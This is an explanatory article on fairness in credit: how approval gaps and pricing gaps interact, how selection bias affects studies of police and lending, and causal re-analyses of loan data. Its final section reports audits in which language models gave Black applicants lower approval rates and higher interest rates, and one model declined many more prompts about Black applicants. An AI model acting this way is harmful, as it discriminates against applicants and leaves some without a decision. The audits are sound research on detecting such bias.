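Narrowing the price gap raises the price for the low-valuation group, so fewer of its members buy. If the gap narrows slightly more than in the second row, the seller earns more by charging everyone $255, which is more than anyone in that group would pay. Equalizing access widens the price gap from $175 to $207, because it requires selling to the low-valuation group just below cost.

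Cohen and colleagues also track social welfare (the seller's profit plus the customers' surplus). Under linear demand, a little price fairness raises welfare, but past the point where the seller stops serving a group, welfare drops below its level with no rule. The best and worst levels of price fairness are therefore right next to each other, which is a problem for a regulator who doesn't know customers' valuations. Demand fairness always lowers welfare in this model.

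Who gets shut out depends on who was paying more. In the table, the group with the lower price is shut out. Minority borrowers may pay more because they have less time to shop around or don't know competitors' prices, two reasons Cohen and colleagues mention for high valuations. If so, they are the high-valuation group, and a moderate price rule would lower their price and bring more of them in, but shut out some of the other group. The model applies less well to price differences that reflect risk, because it assumes the same cost for both groups.

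Other work on fair pricing defines fairness differently or assumes the seller knows less. *Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets* (2022) requires similar individuals to face similar prices. The lender's rule of 5% and 9% ignores group membership but does badly by this standard, because two nearly identical applicants on either side of the risk boundary pay rates four percentage points apart. *Technical Note—Fairness-Aware Online Price Discrimination with Nonparametric Demand Models* considers a seller that must learn demand while following a price-fairness rule. The total revenue the seller loses over T periods grows at least in proportion to T^(4/5), so multiplying the number of periods by ten reduces the average loss per period by only about 37%.

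### One score behind both decisions

Suppose a lender uses one risk score both to approve applicants and to price their loans. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants and are equally risky, but the score overstates the risk of 50 people in group B. It rates 30 low-risk people as high-risk and 20 high-risk people as too risky for any loan.

| | Group A | Group B, old score | Group B, new score for approvals only | Group B, new score for both |
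|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowers at 5% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Borrowers at 9% | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Denied | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Average interest rate | 6.0% | 7.0% | 7.5% | 6.0% |

If the lender corrects the score and uses it for both decisions, the approval gap falls from 20 percentage points to zero and the raw treatment disparity from 100 basis points to zero. Both improve because the score was corrected, not because one decision improved the other. This matters to a regulator who works only on approvals. If the lender uses the corrected score only for approvals, the approval gap still closes, but the 20 new borrowers pay 9%, the 30 people with the wrong rating keep paying 9%, and the disparity in rates widens to 150 basis points.

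It also matters where the errors are, because errors near the cutoff affect approvals, while errors among the safest applicants affect only what they pay. A more accurate score can also hurt the disadvantaged group. If the old score understated group B's risk, correcting it would mean more denials and higher rates for that group. If the old score was accurate and the lender adjusts it anyway to make the groups equal, the lender will charge some borrowers less than they cost and face the profit problem again.

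In the feedback example, correcting the southern district's estimated risk from 18% to 10% would get its residents approved and, at a lender that prices by risk, also lower their rates.

### Comparing terms after a biased first decision

To tell these mechanisms apart, researchers need to know whether a lender's pricing is fair, but they usually see prices only for people the lender approved. If the approvals were biased, the approved members of the two groups differ in ways that can hide unfair pricing.

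Suppose each group has 50 strong and 50 marginal applicants. The lender approves everyone in group A but only the strong applicants in group B. It charges strong applicants in group A 5% and marginal ones 9%, and it charges borrowers in group B one percentage point more than comparable borrowers in group A. Borrowers in group A pay 7% on average and borrowers in group B pay 6%. Group B seems to get the better deal because the lender screened it more harshly and approved only its strong applicants.

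Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, make this argument about studies of police violence. Police records cover the people whom officers stopped. Researchers commonly used these records to compare how often officers used force against minority and white people, controlling for the circumstances. But if officers stop minority civilians for things they would overlook in white civilians, the recorded stops of the two groups are not alike, which is a problem for the comparison.

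| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Serious encounters, in which officers stop everyone | 100 | 100 |
| Uses of force in those | 60 | 50 |
| Minor encounters | 100 | 100 |
| Stops in those | 100 | 0 |
| Uses of force in those | 20 | 0 |
| Force per recorded stop | 40% | 50% |
| Force per encounter | 40% | 25% |

Officers use more force against minority civilians than against white civilians in serious encounters. But the records also include minor stops, which lower the average for minority civilians enough that officers appear to treat white people more harshly.

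Knox and colleagues derive a correction. Let ρ be the share of minority stops that would not have happened to a white person. The effect of race on force, among the minority civilians whom officers stopped, is then

observed difference + ρ × rate of force in white stops

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the effect is −10 + 0.5 × 50 = 15 percentage points. The 0.5 × 50 term is added because a white person in one of the minor encounters would not have been stopped, and so would have faced no force.

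Knox and colleagues couldn't calculate ρ from stop records, so they took a value of roughly a third from earlier research and reanalysed about 5 million stops in New York City between 2003 and 2013. The usual method implied that racial bias led officers to handcuff 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians, while the corrected estimate was about 56,000. The correction also raised the estimated share of uses of force against these groups that were discriminatory from 10% to 39%. These figures are rough because they depend on ρ, and a later *Corrigendum* deals with the values of ρ behind one of the article's tables.

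The correction also assumes that officers never stop a white person where they would let a minority civilian pass, and that force is at least as likely in encounters where officers would stop anyone as in discretionary stops. If discretionary stops were more violent, for instance because the most aggressive officers make them, the usual comparison could overstate discrimination in the use of force.

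For lending, the method suits loan amounts better than interest rates. A denied applicant receives zero dollars, just as someone the police don't stop experiences zero force. But a denied applicant has no interest rate to put in the formula. Statisticians call this problem "truncation by death", and Knox and colleagues point out that some quantities they can estimate for policing can't be estimated when it occurs.

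### When the comparison is still valid

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, argue that bias in the first decision does not necessarily prevent researchers from estimating bias in the second. They consider prosecutors deciding whether to charge people the police have arrested. The arrests may well be discriminatory, but they happen before the prosecutor learns the person's race from the file. Researchers can therefore ask the narrower question of whether the prosecutor would have charged more or fewer of the arrested people if the same files had given a different race.

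In the policing example, the 15 percentage points include the harm of being stopped. The narrower question excludes that harm, and its answer is 10 points in the serious encounters. In the minor ones, the answer depends on how often officers would have used force against white people if they had stopped them.

Gaebler and colleagues prove that researchers can answer the narrower question from second-stage records under two conditions. The first is *subset ignorability*: among arrested people with the same recorded characteristics, the race that the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would decide the case under either race. This holds if the researcher has all the information that the prosecutor used. The second condition is *overlap*, which means that every type of case in the data must include some people of each race. The estimate then takes three steps:

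1. Sort the arrested people into sets with the same recorded characteristics.
2. Within each set, subtract the charging rate for white people from the rate for Black people.
3. Average the differences, weighting each set by its share of all arrests.

They tested this on simulated data with 25 combinations of bias in arrests and bias in charging. When the analysis included everything the simulated prosecutor saw, the estimates centred on the true value no matter how biased the arrests were, and 94% to 96% of the 95% confidence intervals contained it. When they left out the police officer's report, the method underestimated discrimination, and at most 30% of the intervals contained the true value.

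They then applied it to 25,918 felony arrests of Black and white people in a large US county. Prosecutors charged 51% of the Black arrestees and 50% of the white ones. After adjustment, the charging rate for Black people was 0.8 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from 1.8 points lower to 0.2 points higher. This result is not very secure, because missing information as influential as the alleged offence could change its sign, though information as influential as criminal history would not.

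A finding of no disparity at the second stage also doesn't show whether the first stage was fair. In the county's drug-possession cases, prosecutors charged Black and white people at nearly identical rates, yet 62% of the people they charged were Black, far above the Black share of the county's population.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, answer that subset ignorability is a "knife-edge" condition. Suppose officers stop minority civilians for both assault and jaywalking, but white civilians only for assault. The recorded groups are then comparable only if officers would be exactly as violent towards a jaywalker as towards someone committing assault. If the groups also differed before the stop in ways the records leave out, the bias from those differences has to cancel the selection bias exactly. They see no reason to expect such a coincidence.

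Knox and colleagues accept that the condition holds if the first decision is unbiased, or if no unrecorded factor affects both decisions. This narrows the disagreement considerably. If the researcher has the complete file, an unbiased prosecutor treats two cases with identical files the same way, whatever led to the arrests, so the condition doesn't depend on biases happening to cancel out. With police force, the same officer makes both decisions, and his suspicion or mood affects both without appearing in the records. Gaebler and colleagues say that such cases, especially the use of force, are hard to handle. Knox and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument about police violence, and Gaebler and colleagues have the stronger argument about decisions that a separate person or system makes from a written file.

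Lending includes both kinds of case. If software sets the interest rate from the application data, an auditor who has those data can compare the rates of borrowers with similar applications, even if the approvals were biased. If one loan officer meets the applicant, decides whether to approve her and then negotiates the rate, the auditor faces much the same problem as someone studying police use of force.

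In the example with strong and marginal applicants, an auditor who can see applicants' strength will compare strong borrowers across groups and correctly find that those in group B pay 100 basis points more. The auditor can't make the same comparison for marginal borrowers, because the lender approved none from group B, so the data can't show what it would have charged them.

Now suppose the lender ends its approval bias and accepts group B's marginal applicants at 10%. Group B's average rate rises from 6% to 8%, while group A's stays at 7%. A study of average rates would show group B going from paying 100 basis points less than group A to paying 100 more, although the lender overcharged group B by the same amount before and after the reform.

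## Re-analysis of lending data: a fair approval model leaves unequal terms

Researchers can test part of this question by applying a model that selects borrowers fairly to loans a bank has already made, then checking whether the selected loans have more equal terms. Majumdar and colleagues did this with four lending datasets. In all four, women had smaller loans than they were estimated to have had as men, with or without the fair model. With the model, the gap was smaller in two datasets and larger in the other two.

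### The German Credit pilot

Kanubala and colleagues first tried the approach on German Credit, a standard test dataset of 1,000 loans in fairness research. They treated the loan's amount and duration as the bank's decisions and estimated what each borrower would have received if they had been the other sex. For simplicity, they assumed all relationships in the data were linear.

| | Loan amount | Duration | Odds of repaying |
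|---|---|---|---|
| Women, if treated as men | +20% | +10% | −9% |
| Men, if treated as women | −16% | −9% | +10% |

Odds are the chance of repaying divided by the chance of defaulting, so these effects are smaller than they sound. A man with a 70% chance of repaying would have about a 72% chance if he were given a woman's loan terms.

About three quarters of the difference in loan amount came directly from the borrower's sex, and the rest came from other characteristics that differ between men and women. For loan duration, the direct share was about 42%.

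Kanubala and colleagues conclude that men got preferential treatment, which made them more likely to default. It is therefore unclear what fairer terms would be. If the problem is that women get too little money, they should get larger loans, but if the problem is that men default too often, men should get smaller ones. The later study has the same ambiguity, and its repair method gives men smaller loans.

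### What a borrower would have received

Majumdar and colleagues dropped the assumption of linearity and added the test with a fair approval model. In their causal graph, sex (S) can affect a person's characteristics (X), both can affect the loan terms (Z), and all three can affect repayment (Y). The graph leaves out the approval decision (D) because everyone in the data was approved.

Each variable also depends on an unobserved background factor, such as whatever makes one woman earn more than another. To estimate what a female borrower would have received as a man, the method changes her sex and keeps her background factors the same.

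Suppose women earn $30,000 and men $40,000, plus or minus a personal factor. The lender offers $2,000, plus $200 for every $1,000 of income, plus $500 if the applicant is a man, and again there is a personal factor on top. A woman who earns $35,000 has a loan of $8,500. The calculation takes three steps:

1. *Abduction*: infer her background factors. She earns $5,000 more than the base for women, and her loan is $500 below the $9,000 that the formula gives.
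2. *Action*: change her sex to male.
3. *Prediction*: run the equations again with the same factors. Her income becomes $45,000 and her loan $11,000.

She would have received $2,500 more as a man. The average of such differences over a group is the group's *total treatment disparity*. The *direct treatment disparity* is the difference that remains with her other characteristics held fixed. With her income still at $35,000, she would have received $9,000 as a man, which is $500 more than she did receive. The other $2,000 comes through income.

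Majumdar and colleagues liken a total disparity of zero to demographic parity, and a direct disparity to disparate treatment. A lender that ignores sex but lends according to income could therefore have a large total disparity and no direct disparity.

Two further measures estimate how the loan terms affect repayment. The researchers predict whether a woman would repay the loan she would have received as a man, with her sex and income unchanged. They then count how many people's outcomes change, separately for those who defaulted and those who repaid. If larger loans would not have made women default more, the lender can't use default risk to justify giving them smaller ones.

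The total version of this test is an odd comparison. Suppose the woman can repay any loan of up to 30% of her income, or $10,500. She would repay the $9,000 loan but default on the $11,000 one, which the lender would offer to someone earning $45,000. Her default would be weak evidence of whether the lender had been too cautious with women on her income. The direct version avoids this problem.

### Learning the equations from data

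In practice nobody knows the equations, so Majumdar and colleagues estimate them with a *causal normalizing flow*, a neural network that can convert each borrower's record into background factors and back again. They run it forwards for the abduction step, then change the borrower's sex and run it in reverse for the prediction step.

The researchers only have to specify the causal order of S, X, Z and Y. They treat X and Z as blocks, so they don't have to decide whether, say, employment affects savings. The network can also learn that a possible effect is zero.

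Calculating the direct disparity takes an extra step because changing the woman's sex would normally change her income as well. The method finds the background factor that would keep her income the same. In the example, a man earning $35,000 is $5,000 below the base for men, so the calculation replaces her income factor of +$5,000 with −$5,000. It keeps her loan factor of −$500 and arrives at $9,000.

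In an earlier version of the paper, Majumdar and colleagues tested the method on two artificial datasets of 5,000 people each, for which they knew the true equations. Its estimates of total disparities were within about 10% of the truth, but some estimates of direct disparities were off by as much as 25%. Errors on real loans could be larger, since the artificial data met the method's assumptions.

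### Two kinds of outcome

| | Loans | Terms studied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York mortgages, 2017 | 166,637 | Amount, preapproval | Applicant accepted the offer |
| Texas mortgages, 2017 | 399,354 | Amount, preapproval | Applicant accepted the offer |
| Home Credit | 98,859 | Amount, instalment | Borrower repaid |
| German Credit | 1,000 | Amount, duration, instalment rate | Borrower repaid |

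The mortgage records come from reports that US lenders file under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The records include no repayment history, so Majumdar and colleagues used a different outcome: whether an approved applicant took the loan. They removed applications that banks had denied.

This changes what the fairness test means, because the model predicts who would accept an offer, not who would repay. A bank might use such a model for marketing, but it isn't an approval model in the usual sense. Only the Home Credit and German Credit datasets concern credit risk.

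### Selecting borrowers with equalized odds

For each dataset, Majumdar and colleagues trained a predictor to satisfy equalized odds. They then compared the treatment disparity among all the borrowers in the test data with the disparity among those the predictor selected. These are the median estimates of how much more women would have received as men:

| | All loans | Loans the predictor selected | Change |
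|---|---|---|---|
| New York: amount | $30,000 | $28,000 | −7% |
| Texas: amount | $19,000 | $21,000 | +11% |
| Home Credit: amount | 7,834 rupees | 8,607 rupees | +10% |
| Home Credit: instalment | 1,005 rupees | 1,032 rupees | +3% |
| German Credit: amount | 272 marks | 190 marks | −30% |
| German Credit: duration | 1.15 months | 0.94 months | −18% |

The bank had already set the terms, so the predictor could only keep or drop each loan. Suppose three women would have received $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000 more if they had been men, an average of $30,000. Dropping the third woman lowers the average to $15,000 and dropping the first raises it to $40,000, but the remaining women's loans stay the same.

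The test therefore isolates the composition effect, the change in average terms that comes from a different mix of borrowers. There was no particular reason to expect this effect to favour women, since equalized odds does not depend on the size of these gaps, and the mixed results are consistent with that. The predictor was also unlikely to select only borrowers whom the bank had treated equally.

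The 30% fall in German Credit is the only large change, and the fall is smaller when measured by what men would have lost if the bank had treated them as women. That amount fell by 11%, from 238 marks to 212.

These results support Majumdar and colleagues' claim that predictive fairness does not eliminate treatment disparities. But they don't show how a lender's terms would change if it adopted a fair approval model. A real lender could change its terms in response, for instance to protect its profits. Also, the predictor can only remove people from a pool the bank had already approved, whereas many fairness reforms would add people the bank used to turn down. Those people have no recorded terms, so this test could not detect the rise in average rates that can follow when a lender accepts riskier applicants.

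Third, the main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fairness, because the predictor both rejects people predicted to default and follows a fairness rule. An ordinary predictor without that rule would also change the mix of borrowers. Comparing the loans that the two predictors select would measure the effect of the rule itself.

### Who chose the loan amount?

Most of the gap in mortgage amounts comes through borrowers' characteristics. With those characteristics held fixed, women would have received $7,000 more in New York and $3,000 more in Texas if they had been men. The equalized-odds predictor left both figures unchanged to the nearest thousand.

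In Home Credit, the direct gap has the opposite sign. In total, a woman would have received 7,834 rupees more as a man. As a man with the same characteristics, she would have received 797 rupees less, and each instalment would have been 708 rupees higher. The earlier version describes women as having smaller loans and higher instalments, but by the paper's sign convention the direct figures favour women. Men seem to pay more to borrow less, though a shorter loan could also explain the higher instalments. The predictor did not remove this difference either, and the direct gap in amounts grew from 797 to 973 rupees.

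The price of the goods that the loan pays for, one of the characteristics in the Home Credit analysis, probably explains much of the difference between the total and direct figures. Someone who buys a cheaper washing machine needs a smaller loan. When the method changes a woman's sex without holding her characteristics fixed, it also changes the price of what she is buying, so the total gap can reflect what men and women buy as well as the bank's decisions.

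The assumption that banks set the terms is also open to doubt for mortgages, because people who buy cheaper homes borrow less. In addition, the researchers removed information about co-applicants from the mortgage data. If a couple's loan is counted under the sex of the first person on the form, and that person is usually the man, part of the gap could be between couples and single women.

A total disparity may still matter if women buy cheaper homes because of discrimination elsewhere. But a bank could not close it by treating similar applicants alike, and women might not want larger loans.

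Majumdar and colleagues check whether women would have turned down larger mortgages. Among New York women who had accepted their loans, only 0.4% would have refused the amount they would have received as men. This suggests that larger offers would have deterred few women, but it doesn't show whether the women could have afforded the payments.

### Men who would have repaid on other terms

The effects on repayment are clearest for men in German Credit. Of the men who defaulted, 12.3% would have repaid if given the terms they would have received as women. Of those the equalized-odds predictor approved, 9.1% would have. If the causal estimates are right, the predictor would still have approved some men who defaulted because of their loan terms.

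In Home Credit, the share rose from 2.5% to 3.1% under the predictor. Of the men who had repaid, only about 1% in German Credit and 0.05% in Home Credit would have defaulted on women's terms.

Majumdar and colleagues give no margins of error or counts for these results, but it is possible to work backwards from the percentages. The German Credit figures fit a test set of 400 loans:

| | Defaulted | Repaid |
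|---|---|---|
| Men | 73 | 206 |
| Of whom the outcome changes on women's terms | 9 | 2 |
| Women | 47 | 74 |
| Of whom the outcome changes on men's terms | 2 | 2 |

The 9.1% would then be either 2 men out of 22 or 4 out of 44. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 29% in the first case and from about 3% to 22% in the second. The original 12.3% is well inside both intervals, so the data are not enough to tell whether the predictor made any difference. The intervals also don't account for errors in the causal model's estimates of how each man would have fared with a different loan.

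By the same arithmetic, the predictor appears to have selected 55 of the 74 women who repaid (74%) but only 123 or 124 of the 206 men who did (60%). Equalized odds requires these true-positive rates to be equal. A predictor can satisfy that rule on its training data and violate it on new data, especially with samples this small. If the reconstruction is correct, the predictor in the German Credit test was meant to satisfy equalized odds but did not quite do so.

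The estimates also vary between versions of the study. In the earlier version, the estimated share of defaulting men who would have repaid was 8%, not 12.3%. That difference is larger than the gap between 12.3% and 9.1%.

The counts imply that men's terms would have had no net effect on women's repayment, since two women who defaulted would have repaid and two who repaid would have defaulted. The pilot found that men's terms would reduce women's odds of repaying by 9%. With so few cases, the two results don't seriously conflict, but they also don't establish that women could safely have borrowed more.

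### Giving men women's terms

Majumdar and colleagues also try to make the terms fair. Their method produces a "treatment-fair" dataset that a lender could use to train future models. It first identifies the disadvantaged group, defined as the one whose worse terms did not lead to better outcomes. It then gives each member of that group the terms they would have had in the other group and estimates whether they would have repaid.

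In both repayment datasets, the researchers chose men as the disadvantaged group because some men defaulted as a result of their larger loans. The repair therefore gives men the same terms as women and leaves women's loans unchanged. This removes much of the disparity by lending less to men, which does not help women who wanted larger loans.

They evaluated the repair by the lender's expected loss (the loan amount multiplied by the chance of default) and the borrower's cost (the expected interest).

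| | Women | Men, original terms | Men, women's terms | Change for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home Credit: lender's loss (rupees) | 586,693 | 576,590 | 568,157 | −1.5% |
| Home Credit: borrower's interest (rupees) | 290,209 | 422,114 | 391,111 | −7% |
| German Credit: lender's loss (marks) | 1,221 | 1,164 | 940 | −19% |
| German Credit: borrower's interest (marks) | 312 | 496 | 394 | −21% |

Both measures improve, and Majumdar and colleagues conclude that fairer terms benefit both lenders and borrowers. But both measures tend to improve when a lender simply lends less. If a bank halved every loan and the same people defaulted, its expected loss and its customers' interest would both fall by half. Neither measure includes the interest the bank gives up or the value of the money to the borrower.

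The interest figures also rest on strong assumptions, set out in the earlier version, because neither file records the interest rate. For German Credit, the researchers assumed that everyone paid 10%, so men's lower interest cannot come from lower rates. For Home Credit, they worked out interest from the instalments and assumed that every loan ran for 15 years. Without recorded rates, neither dataset can show whether the repair made interest rates fairer.

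The repair did not benefit everyone in the artificial data, where women had the larger and longer loans. In the first of the two datasets, giving women men's terms cut the lender's expected loss on them by 24% but raised the interest they were expected to pay by 53%. This is probably because the formula multiplies interest by the chance of repaying, so a borrower's expected cost rises as they become more likely to repay. Majumdar and colleagues take the result as a sign that lenders need better ways to choose terms. The result is also a reason to doubt the measure, since a borrower who avoids default is hardly worse off for having paid the interest.

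### From repaired terms back to approvals

To test whether fairer terms lead to fairer approvals, a lender could train one approval model on the original data and another on the repaired data, then compare the approval gaps. Majumdar and colleagues report that models trained on the repaired data led to better outcomes and predicted about as well as before. They do not report in the published article whether the approval gap changed.

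The reconstructed counts give a rough idea of what to expect in German Credit. About 74% of men and 61% of women repaid. On women's terms, nine men who defaulted would have repaid and two who repaid would have defaulted, which raises the men's rate to 76%. The repaired data would therefore show a larger difference between the sexes. Unless a rule prevented it, a model trained on that data would probably approve relatively more men, so making the terms more equal would widen the approval gap.

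The effect should go the other way in Home Credit, where men had the higher risk scores, but it would be tiny. If 10% of men defaulted, for example, giving men the women's terms would raise their repayment rate by only about 0.2 percentage points.

A lender can also keep the dataset unchanged and switch to the treatment-neutral risk score, which assumes the same mix of terms for everyone. Suppose a man has a 30% risk of default on a 48-month loan and a 20% risk on a 12-month loan. If half of men and a quarter of women get the long loan, his score is 25% using men's mix of terms and 22.5% using women's.

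Majumdar and colleagues found that men's scores fell more in German Credit. But a lower score is accurate only if the lender also changes the terms. If the man in the example gets a 48-month loan, his risk is still 30%, whatever his score. A lender that used the new scores to approve more men but kept the old terms would have more defaults than it expected, and those defaults would enter the next round of data.

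### Hidden causes and missing information

All the estimates of repayment assume that no hidden factor affects both the loan terms and the outcome. Suppose two men look identical in the records, but one has large medical bills. He asks for more money over a longer period and then defaults. The model would attribute the default to the loan's size and length and predict that he'd have repaid a smaller loan, even though the bills might have caused him to default anyway.

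Majumdar and colleagues say that characteristics the lender can't see would affect only the direct measures. This depends on their assumption that the data include everything the lender used to set the terms. A bank analysing its own files might come close to having all that information, but the researchers used public datasets, so they were in the position of an outside auditor. The earlier version acknowledges that missing information can distort an outside auditor's estimates more broadly. In the medical bills example, the total effect on repayment would also be wrong.

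The method also needs overlap, meaning that similar people must have received a range of terms. Majumdar and colleagues show that men's and women's loans cover similar ranges overall, which is encouraging but doesn't establish overlap among similar people. Many women could have received large loans even if hardly any women with low savings did, and the model would then have to extrapolate.

German Credit also has a problem with the variable for sex. The file combines sex and marital status in one field, which the researchers had to split. They describe how they classified single and divorced or separated people, but don't mention married men or women. Random mistakes in this variable would usually make the sexes look more alike, but mistakes that followed marital status could create a difference, because married and single people may want different loans. German Credit is the study's smallest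 and least reliable dataset, yet it produced the largest effects on repayment and the largest change under the fair predictor.

A lender could avoid most of these problems with an experiment. Majumdar and colleagues suggest trying the new terms on a small group of borrowers and seeing how they repay. If the lender assigned those terms at random, hidden factors such as medical bills would be equally common, on average, among borrowers with the new terms and those with the old. The lender could then retrain its approval model on each group's repayment records and measure the approval gap directly.

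## Controlled experiments with language models and loan officers

Because researchers can't randomly assign a race or sex to people, they randomly assign one to loan applications. In these experiments, both a language model and a group of human loan officers approved two groups about equally often but gave one of them worse terms. There is much less evidence on whether making approvals fairer also makes terms fairer, or the reverse, because the experiments mostly measured both gaps at once or changed both decisions together.

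In this kind of experiment, called an audit, a researcher takes one application, changes only the applicant's name, race or sex, and compares the decisions. The re-analyses of lending data had to estimate what a woman would have received as a man, whereas in an audit the researcher resubmits her application with a man's name on it. Hidden factors such as medical bills can't explain a gap between the two decisions, so the gap is an adjusted disparity rather than a raw one.

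### One prompt, two decisions

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024, revised August 2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, asked language models for an approval decision and an interest rate in the same prompt. They took 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022 and made six versions of each, combining three credit scores (640, 715 and 790) with two races (Black and white), for a total of 6,000 prompts. Each prompt also listed the loan amount, property value, income, debts and state. The model had to answer with a 1 or 0 for approval and a rate between 3% and 10%, in half-point steps.

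The model had to output an interest rate for every loan, including those it would deny. Real lending records have no rates for denied loans, and *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025), an audit of a fintech lender, could assess pricing but not approvals. Here each group has 3,000 approval decisions and 3,000 rates for the same applications, which rules out a composition effect.

The baseline model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo (2024), approved 96% of the white applicants and 87% of the Black ones, a gap of 8.5 percentage points before rounding. The average interest rate was 4.38% for white applicants and 4.73% for Black applicants, a 35-basis-point gap. Both gaps were wider for weaker applications. At a credit score of 654, they were 13.3 percentage points and 47 basis points. On a $334,000 loan over 30 years, the higher rate would cost a Black borrower about $35,700 in extra interest.

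The two answers are not fully separate, because the model had already written the 1 or 0 when it wrote the rate. If it quoted rates two percentage points higher when it denied a loan, for example, the extra denials of Black applicants would by themselves produce 17 of the 35 basis points. This can't be the whole explanation, since some other models approved both groups equally and still quoted Black applicants higher rates.

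The exact sizes of the gaps are also not very reliable. When Bowen and colleagues repeated the experiment three months later, the gaps had grown to 13.5 percentage points and 44 basis points.

### Names, cities and other signals

A lender is unlikely to tell a model the applicant's race, but the model may see a name or an address. Bowen and colleagues therefore replaced the stated race with names that most people in a survey perceived as Black or white. In another version, they gave the applicant's city, using the cities with the highest and lowest shares of Black residents in each state. They also tried other groups. These are the results for the baseline model:

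| Comparison | Difference in approval (percentage points) | Difference in rate (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black rather than white, race stated | −8.5 | +35 |
| Black rather than white, by name | −1.3 | +10 |
| City with most rather than fewest Black residents | −0.3 (not significant) | +6 |
| Hispanic rather than no race stated | −1.2 | +12 |
| Asian rather than no race stated | −0.1 (not significant) | −6 |
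| Aged 50 rather than 30 | −0.3 (not significant) | +4 |
| Aged 70 rather than 30 | −1.6 | +17 |
| Female rather than male | +0.5 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) |

In three of the eight comparisons, the interest rate differs significantly but the approval rate doesn't, and the reverse never happens. An auditor who looked only at approvals would have found no bias by city, and would have missed the slightly lower interest rates the model gave to Asian applicants and to 30-year-olds compared with 50-year-olds.

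The city comparison shows how different the two measures are. An approval gap of 0.3 percentage points amounts to about nine approvals out of 3,000, while a rate gap of 6 basis points amounts to roughly 370 half-point steps.

### Telling the model to use no bias

Bowen and colleagues then tried to remove the gaps by changing the prompt. In one version, they told the model before each of the two questions to use no bias in its decision. In another, they told it to comply with fair-lending law.

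| | White applicants | Black applicants | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"No bias":** change in approval (percentage points) | +0.2 | +8.8 | none |
| Change in rate (basis points) | −10.7 | −32.1 | 13.8 |
| **Fair-lending law:** change in approval (percentage points) | −4.2 | +1.9 | 2.4 |
| Change in rate (basis points) | +17.9 | +7.5 | 24.8 |

The "no bias" instruction eliminated the approval gap but only about 60% of the interest rate gap. A lender that tested only approvals would have concluded that the instruction worked completely.

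The legal wording narrowed both gaps, but it also made loans more expensive for everyone. Black applicants' rates went up, and the rate gap shrank only because white applicants' rates went up more.

Both gaps moved in the same direction under both instructions, but this doesn't show that improving one kind of fairness improves the other, because neither instruction applied only to approvals. The "no bias" sentence came before both questions, and the legal wording covered more than approvals. The result resembles what happens when a lender corrects a risk score it uses for both decisions. To test whether one kind of fairness affects the other, a researcher could put the "no bias" sentence before the approval question only and see whether the rates change. Also asking for the rate in a separate prompt would show how much of any change came from the model having just written its approval decision.

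### Why equal approvals can hide unequal rates

The baseline model approved more than nine in ten applications, so most applicants were well above its effective cutoff. A small penalty for race changes the approval decision only for the few applicants near that cutoff, but it can change the interest rate for anyone. Bowen and colleagues similarly suggest that a rate leaves room for subtler differences than a yes-or-no decision.

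Their figures allow a rough check. In the main experiment, 61 points of credit score changed the approval rate by 4.3 percentage points and the interest rate by 69 basis points. A rate gap of 35 basis points is therefore equivalent to losing about 31 points of credit score, and losing 31 points would reduce approvals by about 2.2 percentage points. The same calculation for the other experiments, using the effects of credit score in each, gives the following:

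| | Rate gap (basis points) | Equivalent loss of credit score | Approval gap that loss would cause | Actual approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 35 | 31 points | 2.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Race stated, "no bias" prompt | 14 | 14 points | 0.3 points | none |
| Name | 10 | 8 points | 0.7 points | 1.3 points |
| City | 6 | 6 points | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |

For cities, the approval gap is the size expected from the rate gap, but it is too small to detect with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points. The same is true of the "no bias" prompt, where the remaining rate gap of 14 basis points would imply an approval gap of only 0.3 points. Finding no gap in approvals is therefore weak evidence that the model treated the two groups alike.

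This pattern did not hold in the first row, where the prompt stated the applicant's race and the approval gap was almost four times the size predicted from the interest-rate gap. When most applicants are approved, one group's approval rate has little room to rise, but another's can still fall. The approval decision was therefore less sensitive than the interest rate to faint signals of race, but not to an explicit statement of it.

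Bowen and colleagues also ran the main experiment on seven other models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | White approval | Black approval | Rate gap (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8b | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 87% | 87% | 9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | 96% | 19 |
| Llama 3 70b | 99% | 99% | 24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 74% | 24 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (baseline) | 96% | 87% | 35 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 90% | 82% | 37 |
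| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 74% | 42% | 47 |

All eight models quoted Black applicants significantly higher interest rates, but three had no significant approval gap. Llama 3 8b is the clearest case of a ceiling, since it approved everyone and so couldn't have an approval gap. GPT-4 turned down 13% of each group, so it had room for an approval gap but showed a gap only in rates. By the same conversion, though, its rate gap of 9 basis points would predict an approval gap of less than one percentage point, which would be hard to detect.

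On average across the models, being Black was equivalent to having a credit score about 52 points lower for approval decisions and 22 points lower for interest rates. For the baseline model alone, the figures were about 120 and 30 points.

Models with wider approval gaps also tended to have wider rate gaps, with a correlation of about 0.8, probably because some models respond more strongly to race than others, whatever the question. The correlation doesn't show how closing a model's approval gap would affect its rates. The sample is also small, with eight models, several of them from the same family.

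Claude 3 Opus answered nearly every prompt about a white applicant but only 74% of those about Black applicants. When it didn't answer, it often objected to the inclusion of race. The racial gaps in its approvals and rates cover only the prompts it answered. If a lender used such a model without a backup, some Black applicants would get neither a decision nor a rate.

### What happens inside the model

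Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked for the approval decision and the interest rate in separate prompts, so one answer couldn't influence the other. They used five models with downloadable weights so they could examine the models' internal calculations as well as their answers. When they gave the models full financial profiles of 197 simulated applicants, all five set higher rates for Black applicants on average, by 5 to 32 basis points.

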